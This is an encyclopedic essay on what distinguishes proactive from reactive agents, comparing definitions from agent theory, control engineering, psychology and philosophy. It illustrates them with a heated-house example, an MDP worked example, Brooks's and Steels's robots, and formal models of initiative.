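# Proactive and reactive agency: what separates an agent that shapes its environment from one that only responds to it

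## Agents, environments and the several meanings of "proactive"

In artificial intelligence, control engineering and psychology, "reactive" and "proactive" describe two ways an agent (anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them) can relate to its surroundings. Researchers apply the terms to robots, software assistants and employees, and some now ask whether an AI system built only to respond has begun to shape what it responds to. A reactive agent responds to what reaches it. A proactive agent starts things unprompted, acts ahead of events, or changes its surroundings so that later situations suit it better. "Proactive" is hard to define largely because an agent can do one of these things without doing the others.

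A heated house shows the problem on a small scale. Its indoor temperature T changes from one hour to the next by this rule:

T(next) = T + 0.2 × (outside temperature − T) + heat supplied

The owner wants 20 degrees. "Heat supplied" is the number of degrees the heating adds to the house in that hour, and 0.2 is the fraction of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature that is lost each hour through the walls and roof. If it is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the unheated house loses 4 degrees in the first hour and 3.2 in the next, because the difference has narrowed to 16. Heating that adds 4 degrees an hour keeps the house at 20.

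Engineers use equations of the same form for real buildings. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) models indoor temperature with a factor a = exp(−Δt/RC), where Δt is the length of a time step, R is the building's resistance to heat flow and C is its capacity to store heat. The share of the gap that closes in each step is 1 − a, so a = 0.8 gives the 0.2 above. Insulation raises R, which brings a closer to 1 and makes the share smaller, so someone who can alter the walls can change the 0.2.

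Suppose that the owner can choose between three systems to look after the house:

- A thermostat switches the heating on whenever the indoor temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise.
- A forecast heater also takes in the weather forecast, and starts warming the house before a cold night arrives.
- An insulating system can supply heat like the others, but it can also insulate the walls and so lower the 0.2.

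The forecast heater uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method. The controller computes a sequence of future heating settings, applies only the first, measures how the building responds, and then computes a new sequence (*Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, 2026).

### Which of the three is proactive?

The forecast heater fits the dictionary meaning of "proactive" better than the insulating system does. Merriam-Webster's entry for *proactive* defines it as acting in anticipation of future problems, needs or changes, and explains that people coined the word because "reactive" had no real opposite. Heating engineers use the terms in much the same way. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) applies "reactive" to controllers that use only the outdoor temperature, and contrasts them with controllers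 that use forecasts. By this usage, insulating the walls does not in itself make a system proactive, because it might do so only in response to the heat the house is losing now.

Organisational psychologists would call the insulating system the proactive one. *Proactive Behavior in Organizations* (Crant, 2000) defines proactive behaviour as taking the initiative to improve current circumstances or create new ones, and contrasts it with passively adapting to present conditions. The review also reports a definition from Crant's 1993 work with Thomas Bateman, in which the typical proactive person "effects environmental change" while less proactive people adapt to their circumstances. By that standard, the forecast heater is still adapting, however well it predicts, because it doesn't change the house.

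Later work in the same field adds requirements. In *Making things happen*, Parker, Bindl and Strauss (2010) write that being proactive involves anticipating problems as well as self-initiated efforts to bring about change. A passage from their article that Social Science Space reprints lists the attributes as "self-starting, change oriented, and future focused". By this standard, the insulating system is proactive only if it started the work itself and did so with the future in mind. Crant had already warned that no single definition or theory drives this research.

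Writers on AI assistants often use a different test, based on what the user has asked for. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, count an action as a proactive intervention when the system introduces something that the current request or preset rule does not already settle, such as a new subgoal or a moment to act. The system must also have had a real alternative, which can be silence, and must act from its beliefs about what the user wants, for the benefit of the user or a shared task. A timer that the user set in advance goes off without a further request, but it fails this test because a preset rule fixed its trigger. The thermostat fails for the same reason. The insulating system can pass if it proposes insulation that nobody requested, but if the owner ordered the same insulation, it fails because it is carrying out an instruction.

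Under one respectable usage, all three systems are reactive. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, grade household robots by how much they have to infer. At the lowest level, "reactive assistance", the robot either knows both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it, or works alone. One level up, it knows the goal but must infer how the person will pursue it. At the top level, "unprompted proactive assistance", it knows neither and must infer what the person needs from past behaviour. The owner of the heated house has stated the goal, 20 degrees, and leaves the system to work alone. Read literally, the scale therefore puts even the insulating system at the lowest level. The system would rank higher only if it had to infer that someone wanted a warm house.

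Patel and Chernova made their scale partly because roboticists were using "proactivity" and "anticipation" loosely, to mean choosing the exact moment of an action, opening a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions, or fetching things that a person is about to need. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) finds a similar split in AI research more widely. Some work treats proactivity as anticipating likely needs, and other work treats it as pursuing a goal autonomously over many steps, as when a software agent diagnoses and repairs a bug. These writers would agree on what the three heating systems do, but they disagree about which part of it to call proactive.

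### Agents, environments and policies

Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an agent as a computer system that sits in an environment and can act there on its own to meet the objectives its designers set. Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition. Wooldridge's chapter counts a thermostat as a very simple agent, but *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) does not, because a thermostat cannot act flexibly. The wider definition is more useful for comparing systems because it includes all three heating systems.

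The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect, including other agents and the agent's own later inputs. For example, the air at a thermostat's sensor at nine o'clock is warm partly because the thermostat switched the heating on at eight.

The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. For the house, it includes the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the quality of the walls. An observation is the information the agent receives about the state, and it is usually far from complete. Wooldridge's thermostat receives one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK". It cannot distinguish between states that differ only in whether John Major is Prime Minister, which does no harm, or between states that differ only in whether a frost is coming, which may matter a good deal.

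An action is anything the agent can do to the environment, and a policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to heat if it is too cold and otherwise not to. A policy may also use the history, which is the whole record of earlier observations and actions.

These pieces form a loop. The environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation, its policy selects an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control engineers call the agent in this loop the "controller" and the environment the "plant". The agent seldom has full control over what happens next. Wooldridge points out that switching on the heating may achieve nothing if someone has left the front door open.

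To say whether a policy is a good one, theorists add a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and tries to make large. For the house it could be minus the distance between T and 20 degrees. A Markov decision process is a model of choice over time in which actions affect both the present reward and the next state. With s for the state, a for the action and s′ for the next state, it consists of

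P(s′ | s, a) and R(s, a),

that is, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward to expect from that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything that bears on what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The house fits this model once its state includes whatever helps to predict the weather. The agent's aim is usually the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

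A contextual bandit is a model of repeated choice in which actions affect the present reward but never the next situation:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′), with R(s, a) as before.

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Imagine a service that sets the heating once in each of a long series of unrelated houses. Each setting determines how comfortable that house will be but has no effect on which house comes next. Murphy's example is online advertising, where the state is the page a user is viewing, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw both models as causal diagrams and highlight an arrow from the action to the next state, which appears in the Markov decision process but not in the bandit.

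Leaving that arrow out is an assumption about the world that can be wrong. For example, an advertisement may well change what someone reads next. Gazi and colleagues also point out that the field confusingly uses the same names for types of environment and for the algorithms people usually run in them. An engineer can therefore run a "bandit" algorithm in an environment where its actions do alter later situations, even though the algorithm has no term for that effect.

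All three heating systems have the arrow, so it does not distinguish the proactive one either. Even the thermostat changes the temperature that it will measure an hour later. A Markov decision process allows an agent to influence its own future situations, but whether a particular agent uses that influence depends on its policy.

### Reactivity and pro-activeness in agent theory

The best-known attempt to pin the two words down for computer systems is that of Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*. They list four properties of an agent in what they call the weak sense. Two of these are autonomy, meaning that the agent operates without direct human intervention, and social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents. The other two are:

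- Reactivity: an agent senses what is around it and, when something there changes, responds "in a timely fashion".
- Pro-activeness: agents do more than respond, and "are able to exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

Not every system is reactive in this sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that an agent that behaves the same way whatever it observes "is not even reactive". A heater on a fixed timer is an example, since it runs from six to eight every morning in January and July alike.

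Wooldridge wants an agent to be both reactive and pro-active, so he does not treat the two as opposites. In the later chapter he says the hard part is balancing them. A system that only pursues goals is easy to build. Any ordinary computer procedure does this, starting from certain assumptions and running through its steps to the result the programmer intended. But it carries on even if the assumptions fail halfway through or the goal stops being worth reaching. A system that only reacts is also easy to build, but it may never stay with a goal long enough to reach it. Wooldridge compares the two failures to a manager who presses on with a doomed project and one who flits from project to project. A forecast heater could fail in either way, by heating all night for a frost that never came or by dropping its plan whenever a cloud passed.

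The definition of pro-activeness combines goal-directedness and initiative, which can occur separately. In Wooldridge's example, a procedure has a goal but does nothing until another part of the program calls it. A program that switches the lights on at random moments shows initiative but has no goal. Wooldridge and Jennings open their paper with a case that has both. A digital assistant learns by email that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, "without prompting", begins to look into travel. The email triggered this, so "without prompting" can only mean that nobody had asked for travel plans.

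Their 1995 definition does not require an agent to predict anything, which was the dictionary's entire sense of "proactive". It also does not require the agent to change its environment, which was central to Crant's definition.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest a way out of this sort of tangle. They decline to rank agents on a single scale and treat each one as a point in a space of many dimensions, among them goal-directedness, expectation, planning, learning and autonomy, so that a robotic vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva have different profiles rather than different amounts of one thing. "Proactive" calls for similar treatment. The single word covers five questions about a system, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the rest:

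1. Does it use its past, or only its present observation?
2. Does it start things, or act only when an instruction or event calls for the act?
3. Does it look ahead, so that a prediction of a later state affects what it does now?
4. How much can it change?
5. Is the change what it is after, or a by-product of something else that it does?

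## Reactive behaviour: responding to the present situation

Agent theorists have an exact way to say whether a system uses its past. Wooldridge starts from what he calls a standard agent, which chooses each action on the basis of all the states it has encountered so far. With S for the set of possible states, S* for the set of all sequences of states, and A for the set of actions, a standard agent is a function

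action: S* → A.

A purely reactive agent uses the present state alone:

action: S → A.

The thermostat in the heated house is purely reactive. It turns on the heating if the house is below 20 degrees now, whether the house has been cold for a minute or a week.

Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent standard agent, one that would produce the same possible histories in every environment. The standard agent receives the whole sequence of states, ignores all but the last, and applies the reactive rule to that one. But some standard agents have no purely reactive equivalent. An example is a heater that checks the temperature every hour and switches on only after two cold readings in a row. It stays off after "warm, cold" and switches on after "cold, cold". Both sequences end in the same state, so an agent that responds only to the present state would have to do the same thing after each.

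Real machines rarely store their whole history. They keep a summary of it, and Wooldridge models this with an agent that has internal states. The agent starts in some internal state, updates it after each observation, and chooses its action from the result. With I for the set of internal states and P for the set of observations, it consists of two functions:

next: I × P → I, and action: I → A.

The two-reading heater needs only three internal states: one for when the last reading was warm, one for a single cold reading, and one, in which it heats, for two or more cold readings in a row. Internal states are a practical way for an agent to use history, but they don't let it do anything a standard agent can't. Anyone who has the full sequence of observations can rerun the updates from the beginning and work out the agent's current state, so a function of the sequence can produce the same actions.

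A memoryless policy depends only on the present observation. If the observation reveals the whole state, a memoryless policy is the same as a purely reactive agent. If it reveals only part of the state, the agent may lack information it needs.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

People use "reactive" to mean that a system has no memory, that it acts only when something triggers it, or that it has no model of the world. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

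A system without memory can act without a trigger. For example, a robot may have a rule to wander at random whenever it has no other task. A system that waits for a trigger can have memory, like a doorbell that plays a different tune each time someone presses it. Responding to events can even require memory. Wooldridge's definition of "reactivity", which differs from his definition of "purely reactive", requires an agent to respond to changes in its environment. A single reading of 18 degrees does not show whether the temperature has just fallen, so to respond to the fall, an agent must have kept an earlier reading or have a sensor that registers change directly.

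A memoryless system may also have a model. Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, use "reactive" for agents that may consult a memory, reason about what to do and use a planner. Their running example is a memoryless agent that searches a grid of cells for a missing person. It always picks the farthest point it can see and reach, and a planner works out the route, which requires a model of how moves change the agent's position. In one layout of nine cells, the agent goes from one corner to another, where the farthest visible point is the corner it came from, so it walks back. It repeats this forever and never finds the person.

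### Brooks's robots

The idea that a reactive system has no model comes largely from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In the 1980s, the usual way to build an intelligent robot was to give it a symbolic description of the world and have it reason from that description to an action. This reasoning takes time, and as Wooldridge explains, the world may change before the robot finishes, leaving it with an action that was best when the reasoning began.

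Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposed building robots from many simple activities that run in parallel, each connected to the world through its own sensing and action. In his subsumption architecture, each behaviour pairs a condition with an action. Several behaviours can fire at once, so a fixed ranking determines which one controls the robot, with avoiding obstacles, for instance, ranked above exploring. In Wooldridge's simplified version, the time needed to choose an action grows at most with the square of the number of behaviours or possible observations, whichever is larger. Engineers can also build the rules into hardware that responds within nanoseconds.

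Brooks reported that a series of mobile robots built this way operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. The robots could have some memory, because their behaviours were finite state machines, which can retain a little information from one moment to the next. Brooks rejected a central, symbolic model on which all action depends, but he did not rule out every kind of model. A historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later reply that it was "invalid" to criticise him for ruling out all models, and that a robot could have "partial models of the world".

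Designers had trouble extending the method. The robot's overall behaviour emerges from interactions among its parts, so they had to work largely by trial and error. Wooldridge reports that agents with fewer than about ten layers can be effective, but that with many more the interactions become too complex to understand. He adds that it is hard to see how such agents could learn from experience.

Kirsh (1991) argues more generally, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, that the method should fail where the environment has too few perceptible cues to pick out actions that will do no irreversible harm later. Jigsaw puzzles provide enough cues, because a piece that fits now will not block another piece later. Making tea for guests is harder, because the right amount of water and number of cups depend on how many people are waiting in another room. Kirsh also argues that behaviour controlled by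 the present situation cannot include taking precautions against future dangers.

A purely reactive agent can insulate a house to save on heating in later winters. This contradicts Wooldridge's claim that purely reactive agents must take a "short term" view.

### A far-sighted plan in a lookup table

*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, proves that every finite, discounted Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is memoryless, meaning that it chooses actions using only the current state. A finite process has finitely many states and actions. In a discounted process, a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The policy must also observe the full state. Under these conditions, no policy that uses the history can do better from any starting state.

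Suppose that the owner of the heated house makes one decision each winter. Heating costs 4 if the walls are bare and 2 if they are insulated. Insulating costs 10, including that winter's heating, and lasts forever. The reward is minus the cost, and γ is 0.9. Write v*(s) for the largest total of discounted rewards that any policy can expect from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

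v*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In other words, the best total from here is the best available combination of a reward now and a discounted total from wherever that action leads.

Once the walls are insulated, the best the system can do is heat every winter, which gives −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. If the walls are bare, it can insulate now or put the work off for a winter:

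- Insulate now: −10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −28
- Heat now and insulate next winter: −4 + 0.9 × (−28) = −29.2

Heating a bare house forever would give −40, so the best policy is to insulate at once. The whole policy fits in a table:

| Walls | Action |
|---|---|
| Bare | Insulate |
| Insulated | Heat |

A controller that follows this table has no memory and makes no predictions while it runs. Yet it spends 10 this winter instead of 4 for the sake of later winters, because whoever calculated the −20 looked ahead, and the table stores the result. Kirsh allowed for something like this when he wrote that a creature without reasoning or memory would have to be "pre-tuned to the future".

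Memory doesn't help here because of the Markov assumption. If two histories lead to the same state, they leave the same options with the same prospects, so the same actions are best after both. In the house, the only thing about the past that matters is whether anyone has insulated the walls, which can be seen from their present condition.

For any policy and starting state, the proof in *The Fundamental Theorem* adds up how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. Multiplying each total by the corresponding reward and summing gives the policy's value. A memoryless policy that chooses at random in each state, with probabilities proportional to the original policy's totals for that state, has the same totals and therefore the same value. So using the history cannot raise the best value available from that starting state. The rest of the proof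 shows that a single memoryless policy, which always takes an action that achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation, is best from every starting state.

The result depends on whether the problem has a fixed end. If it does, the policy needs to change over time (He and Cevher, 2024, *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*). For example, if a developer will demolish the house after n winters, and we ignore the discount, insulating costs 10 + 2(n − 1) in total and heating the bare house costs 4n. Insulating is cheaper only if n is more than 4, so the controller has to consider how many winters are left as well as whether the house is insulated.

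The agent may also be unable to see the whole state. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a cart that must pick up a load at one end of a track and deliver it to the other, but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along, it observes the same thing on both journeys, although it should go one way when full and the other when empty. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and uses it to choose a direction.

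Peshkin and colleagues put this bit in the environment. The agent reads it as part of its observation and changes it by acting, so its policy can remain memoryless. They compare this to tying a string around a finger or leaving a book by the door. *The act of remembering* (2020) states the general result that if the external memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policies do as well as the best policy for the original problem.

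### Steels's rock collectors

Luc Steels designed a group of robots that store information in their environment in this way. As Wooldridge tells it, the robots must collect rock samples on a distant planet. The samples lie in clusters, nobody knows where, and the hills prevent the robots from sending messages to each other. Their mothership broadcasts a signal that weakens with distance, so a robot can get home by moving towards a stronger signal. Each robot also carries radioactive crumbs that it can drop, detect and pick up. It follows the first of these rules whose condition holds:

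1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples and at the mothership, drop the samples.
3. If carrying samples anywhere else, drop two crumbs and move towards a stronger signal.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. If there are crumbs, pick up one and move towards a weaker signal.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

Suppose a wandering robot finds a cluster of rocks and carries a sample home, dropping two crumbs at each point on the way. Another robot finds the trail and follows it outwards, picking up one crumb at each point and leaving one. It finds a rock and returns by the same path, dropping two more crumbs at each point, which makes three. Each successful round trip along the trail adds one crumb at every point. When the rocks run out, robots still follow the trail and pick up crumbs, but they have nothing to carry home and so drop none. A trail with three crumbs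 at each point therefore disappears after three such trips.

The robots therefore exploit a good site together and leave once it is empty, although none of them can remember a location or communicate one to another robot. Wooldridge reports that the scheme is close to optimal in many situations, needs very little computing power, and is largely unaffected if a robot breaks down.

The rules are purely reactive only because a robot can sense its own load. It moves towards the mothership if it is carrying samples, and away from the mothership if it is carrying nothing and has found a trail. Without a load sensor, the robot would have the same problem as the cart.

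These robots shape their environment by changing the conditions for later choices. A robot that has never been near a cluster can walk straight to it by following crumbs that another robot dropped. Neither robot predicts anything. Steels, who took part of the idea from how ants forage, worked out in advance what the crumbs would do.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) measure how much memory a trail can save. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made a particular, different observation earlier. In their example, a reader who sees a folded page corner can be certain of having seen the page unfolded before. They prove that a history that contains an artifact can omit at least one observation without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

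Martin and colleagues then trained agents to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action, which could see the shortest path marked on the ground, earned more reward than a learner with 64 weights that saw no path. This comparison favours the trail, since a marked shortest path shows an agent where to go as well as where it has been. In another of their experiments, the path formed as the agents moved, which is closer to how Steels's robots worked. The agents again needed less internal memory, although nobody had designed them to leave trails for that purpose.

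### Surroundings that make simple rules work

Ordinary surroundings can guide an agent so that it has less to remember. *Lifeworld Analysis*, by Agre and Horswill, uses "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary ways people do things in it. For instance, shoppers don't have to remember where each shop keeps its butter, because every grocery has a dairy section they can recognise from a distance.

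The main example is Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. At each step it chooses a food that is already in preparation, looks up the next action in a table, and cleans the tool it needs if that tool is dirty. It stores no plan and no record of what it has done. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and cleaned up, switching between tasks while the butter melted and the bread toasted.

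Agre and Horswill trace this success to the structure of the kitchen. An egg can only go from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, so its condition determines what to do with it next. A dirty tool can always be cleaned. The cook maintains other regularities itself. In one version, it keeps the eggs it is cooking on the counter or in the pan and the rest in the refrigerator, so an egg's position shows whether it is in use. How the cook chooses eggs also matters. If it picked among the uncooked ones in no particular order, it might keep starting new eggs without ever finishing any.

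People also make their surroundings easier to act in. Hospital staff cannot see whether a surface is sterile, so they routinely wash their hands and disinfect rooms, even when there is no immediate need. They can then follow simple rules, such as treating a wrapped tongue depressor as clean and one in the bin as dirty. Agre and Horswill use the term "cognitive autopoiesis" for the ways agents arrange their environments to support their own thinking.

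This partly answers Kirsh's objection that reactive behaviour needs enough cues, because an agent or its designer can supply them. But Toast runs in a simulation where objects change in only a few ways, and Agre and Horswill don't claim that it generalizes widely. They also deny that anyone could live in a wholly reactive way in a real lifeworld.

### What the memoryless definition separates

Agre and Horswill stress that a policy specifies what an agent does in each state but not how it does it. A memoryless system can therefore do a great deal of computation. The forecast heater computes a new plan at every step, but it is purely reactive if its observation includes the indoor temperature and the latest forecast and it carries nothing else over from one step to the next. The insulating system can run on the two-row table above, and the thermostat is also purely reactive. The definition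 thus puts all three in the same class, even though one uses predictions and another alters the house.

The definition does separate these systems from any agent whose past can change how it acts in the same present situation. The heater that waits for two cold readings is one example. Another is a heating system that learns when its owner usually comes home, and so runs differently on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon in its second month than in its first. A system that is still learning cannot be memoryless, because whatever it retains from experience is a form of memory. But learning can produce a memoryless policy, and if the engineers then stop the learning, the resulting system is purely reactive.

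The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. The cart has a memory if its bit counts as part of the cart, and is memoryless if the bit counts as part of the environment, though it moves along the track the same way in either case. Similarly, each of Steels's robots is memoryless, but the robots and their crumbs, taken as one system, keep a record of where the rocks are.

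## Initiative: acting without being prompted

A system shows initiative when it acts without an instruction or triggering event that called for that act. A person who clears a blocked drain that nobody has mentioned is a plain example. Machines are harder to judge, because so many of them start work when nobody is there. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that daemons, the programs that run in a computer's background, already act without prompting. Three cases bring out the difficulty:

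- A payroll program starts itself on the last day of each month, works out what each employee has earned and sends the payments.
- An alarm clock rings at seven because its owner set it the night before.
- An assistant program notices that two meetings in its user's calendar overlap, and offers to move one of them although the user hasn't asked.

The payroll program example comes from *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition that would separate software agents from ordinary programs. Pattie Maes had defined autonomous agents as systems that act autonomously in a complex, changing environment and so achieve the goals their designers set. Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excluded a payroll program. Their own definition requires an agent to sense and act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it will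 sense later.

A payroll program probably fails that definition, because it serves the employer's agenda and the payments it sends rarely change the hours it will read next month. Both reasons would still apply if a clerk launched the program by hand, so the definition doesn't settle whether a program that launches itself shows initiative.

### What it means to start something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* explains that, on the standard theory, a person initiates an action when her own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The theory includes "in the right way" because an intention can cause a movement that isn't an action. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to get rid of the man hanging from it, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. Opponents of the theory hold that a person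 can also start something spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention.

Both sides mainly explain how doing something differs from having something happen to you. A soldier who marches on an officer's order initiates the march in the philosophers' sense, because an intention to obey causes it, but nobody would say the soldier showed initiative. To distinguish the soldier from someone who marches unprompted, we also need to know where the intention came from.

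Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, avoid mental states altogether. They require an agent to be the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird spends very little of its own and still controls where it goes. They also considered statistical influence. That fails for someone who dives off a cliff, since after the first split second the dive is physically almost the same as an accidental fall. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

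dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the agent changes some of those conditions for some period T. The diver's leg muscles change the condition from "standing on rock" to "falling freely", and gravity then pulls the diver down. In the heated house, the 0.2 that governs heat loss is part of Q, and the insulating system changes it.

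An order can start this whole process. The owner's request to insulate the walls is part of E. It alters S, which then alters p, and the equations hold just as they would if nobody had asked. Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and the sugar prompts the swimming. Their condition therefore depends on whether the agent controls the interaction, regardless of what started it.

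*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the condition to ChatGPT and finds it "fundamentally reactive", because a prompt sets it in motion and it has no norms of its own to guide what follows. The bacterium also responds to something outside itself, so this argument must depend mostly on the missing norms. The paper does acknowledge that planning loops, memory and tools shift the asymmetry towards the model. The model then responds partly to its own earlier output, much as the cart in the previous section responded to a bit it had set itself.

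Roboticists come closer to the everyday meaning. *On Proactive Human–AI Systems* (Grosinger, 2022) defines artificial proactivity as the ability to "autonomously initiate anticipatory action based on reasoning", where the action is meant to affect people or their environments. A reactive system, by contrast, responds to explicit requests or outside events. In one of Grosinger's examples, someone is packing for a hike. A robot that considers only the present might fetch the backpack, but one that also predicts a thunderstorm at the destination might warn the hiker instead. A proactive system can also reason that it should do nothing.

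Initiative is only one of the four parts of this definition. A robot that tidies a room unasked, only because it is messy now, shows initiative but does not anticipate anything. Grosinger would not call it proactive, and complains that much research on "proactive" systems leaves out prediction.

The requirement to reason excludes "hard-wired" rules that fire on an external trigger. Foster draws a related line between executing a policy and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired condition, executes corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model can work out a new course of action once someone gives it a goal. This difference is real, but it is separate from whether an agent takes initiative. A coding agent that devises a repair for a bug may be doing exactly what its user requested, while the operator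 applies its prewritten corrections without anyone requesting them at the time.

### A threshold for unprompted acts

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, published in September 2026, João Dias Ferreira gives a formal theory of what he calls governed, proactive agency. It concerns the decision that comes before any task: whether to do something at all, when, and in what form. Three of its definitions are:

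- Reactive: a change in the agent's picture of the world, with everything else the same, can change what the agent does.
- Proactive: no current instruction prompted the behaviour, and the agent's readiness to act had passed a threshold.
- Constrained: the agent only ever selects behaviour that its rules permit.

An agent can have all three properties at once. Proactive behaviour is "governed" if it is permitted, but it is still proactive if it breaks the rules.

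Ferreira counts something as an instruction only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. An email from a stranger demanding an urgent bank transfer is therefore not an instruction, only evidence of a likely scam. A standing arrangement such as "look after my travel" is not an instruction either, because it authorises later acts without commanding any of them. If a user says "send the report" and the assistant sends it and also points out a clash in the diary, only pointing out the clash is proactive.

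The threshold works as follows:

1. The agent holds a set of standing commitments, such as keeping the owner's heating bills low.
2. It appraises the situation, including how urgent it is, what harm could come from doing nothing, how risky it would be to act, and what an interruption would cost.
3. For each commitment that the situation calls on, it computes a readiness to act, λ.
4. It sets one threshold, ϑ, for all of them. Risk, uncertainty, sensitivity, the cost of interrupting and closeness to the limits of its authority raise ϑ. Urgency and the harm of inaction lower it.
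5. If λ > ϑ for more than one commitment, it picks the one the situation calls for most strongly, allowing for their priorities.
6. It selects a permitted behaviour that serves this commitment. Waiting and keeping watch are always among the options.

Suppose that the insulating system has worked out that the walls are wasting money, and that its readiness to mention this is 0.6. While the owner is reading the heating bill, the threshold might be 0.4, and the system speaks. While the owner is asleep it might be 0.9, and the system keeps quiet. A burst pipe would raise the readiness and lower the threshold, so the system would wake the owner. (The numbers are invented, because Ferreira gives no scale.)

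An agent that passes the threshold only has to make a decision, and it may decide to wait. When an agent is silent, the user cannot tell whether it decided to wait or never reached the threshold, so Ferreira wants agents to log the result of each evaluation.

The theory leaves a good deal open, some of it deliberately. Ferreira reports no experiments and leaves the formulas for readiness, the threshold and the value of each behaviour to whoever builds the system. Two engineers could follow the definitions faithfully and build assistants that differ in nearly every decision to interrupt. The first unsolved problem Ferreira lists is security. Urgency lowers the threshold, so anyone who can make a message look urgent can make the agent readier to act.

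It is harder to distinguish a threshold of this kind from an ordinary trigger. Ferreira says that a thermostat is not proactive because its threshold is fixed, whereas ϑ depends on context. But λ > ϑ is the same condition as λ − ϑ > 0, which compares a single number with a fixed level, just as a thermostat does. Any difference must therefore lie in how that number is calculated. Ferreira requires the evaluation to draw on something the system keeps beyond its present input, such as a goal, a memory or an expected consequence, and to weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. Systems can meet both requirements to different degrees, and Ferreira accepts that assessors may score the same system differently.

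The definition also gives odd results for an agent that no one can instruct, because everything it does after passing the threshold counts as proactive. When a free-roaming robot appraises a falling branch and steps aside, it is, by this definition, as proactive as when it decides to plant a garden.

### Testing the accounts

Nearly every account of initiative excludes the payroll program, because the date alone determines whether and when it runs and what it does. Ferreira calls such behaviour "triggered", which is neither commanded nor proactive. Grosinger would call it reactive.

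The verdict changes if the program wakes every night and weighs the chance that a bank holiday will delay the wages against the cost of paying early to the company's cash balance. In most months it pays on the last day, but one December it pays on the 23rd. A clock still wakes the program but no longer determines when it pays. Ferreira explicitly leaves room for proactive behaviour when a clock tick only starts the appraisal, but not when the tick directly produces the behaviour. The December payment would also meet Grosinger's criterion, since the program reasoned about a future delay.

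Starting from within is not enough for initiative. The alarm clock's timer is inside its case, and nothing outside needs to touch it at seven for it to ring. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for this, because they deny that a system is an agent if a local mechanism inside it drives it to act. Grosinger's remark about external triggers fits the clock less well, although a clock doesn't reason. The simplest explanation is that the owner asked for the ringing eight hours earlier, and the delay doesn't make it the clock's initiative. Ferreira cannot quite give this explanation, because in Ferreira's account an instruction has to call for immediate action, and fixed triggers are a separate class.

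Whether the assistant's offer is proactive depends on how it came about. If a programmer wrote a rule that produces the offer whenever two meetings overlap, the assistant is only reacting. If it considered whether the overlap mattered, what would happen if nobody moved a meeting, and whether this was a good moment to mention it, Grosinger and Ferreira would both call the offer proactive. The user sees the same message either way. On the standard philosophical theory, whether the assistant is an agent depends on whether it has intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would grant it intentions if that helps to predict its behaviour, while others would first want to find the right internal states. For Barandiaran and colleagues, it is not an agent in either case, because it neither maintains itself nor generates its own norms.

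### Does everything have a prompt?

We can always find an earlier cause for an act. For example, a calendar entry may prompt an assistant to offer help, and someone's email may have prompted the calendar entry. If an act is unprompted only when nothing led to it, no machine has ever shown initiative, and probably no person has either.

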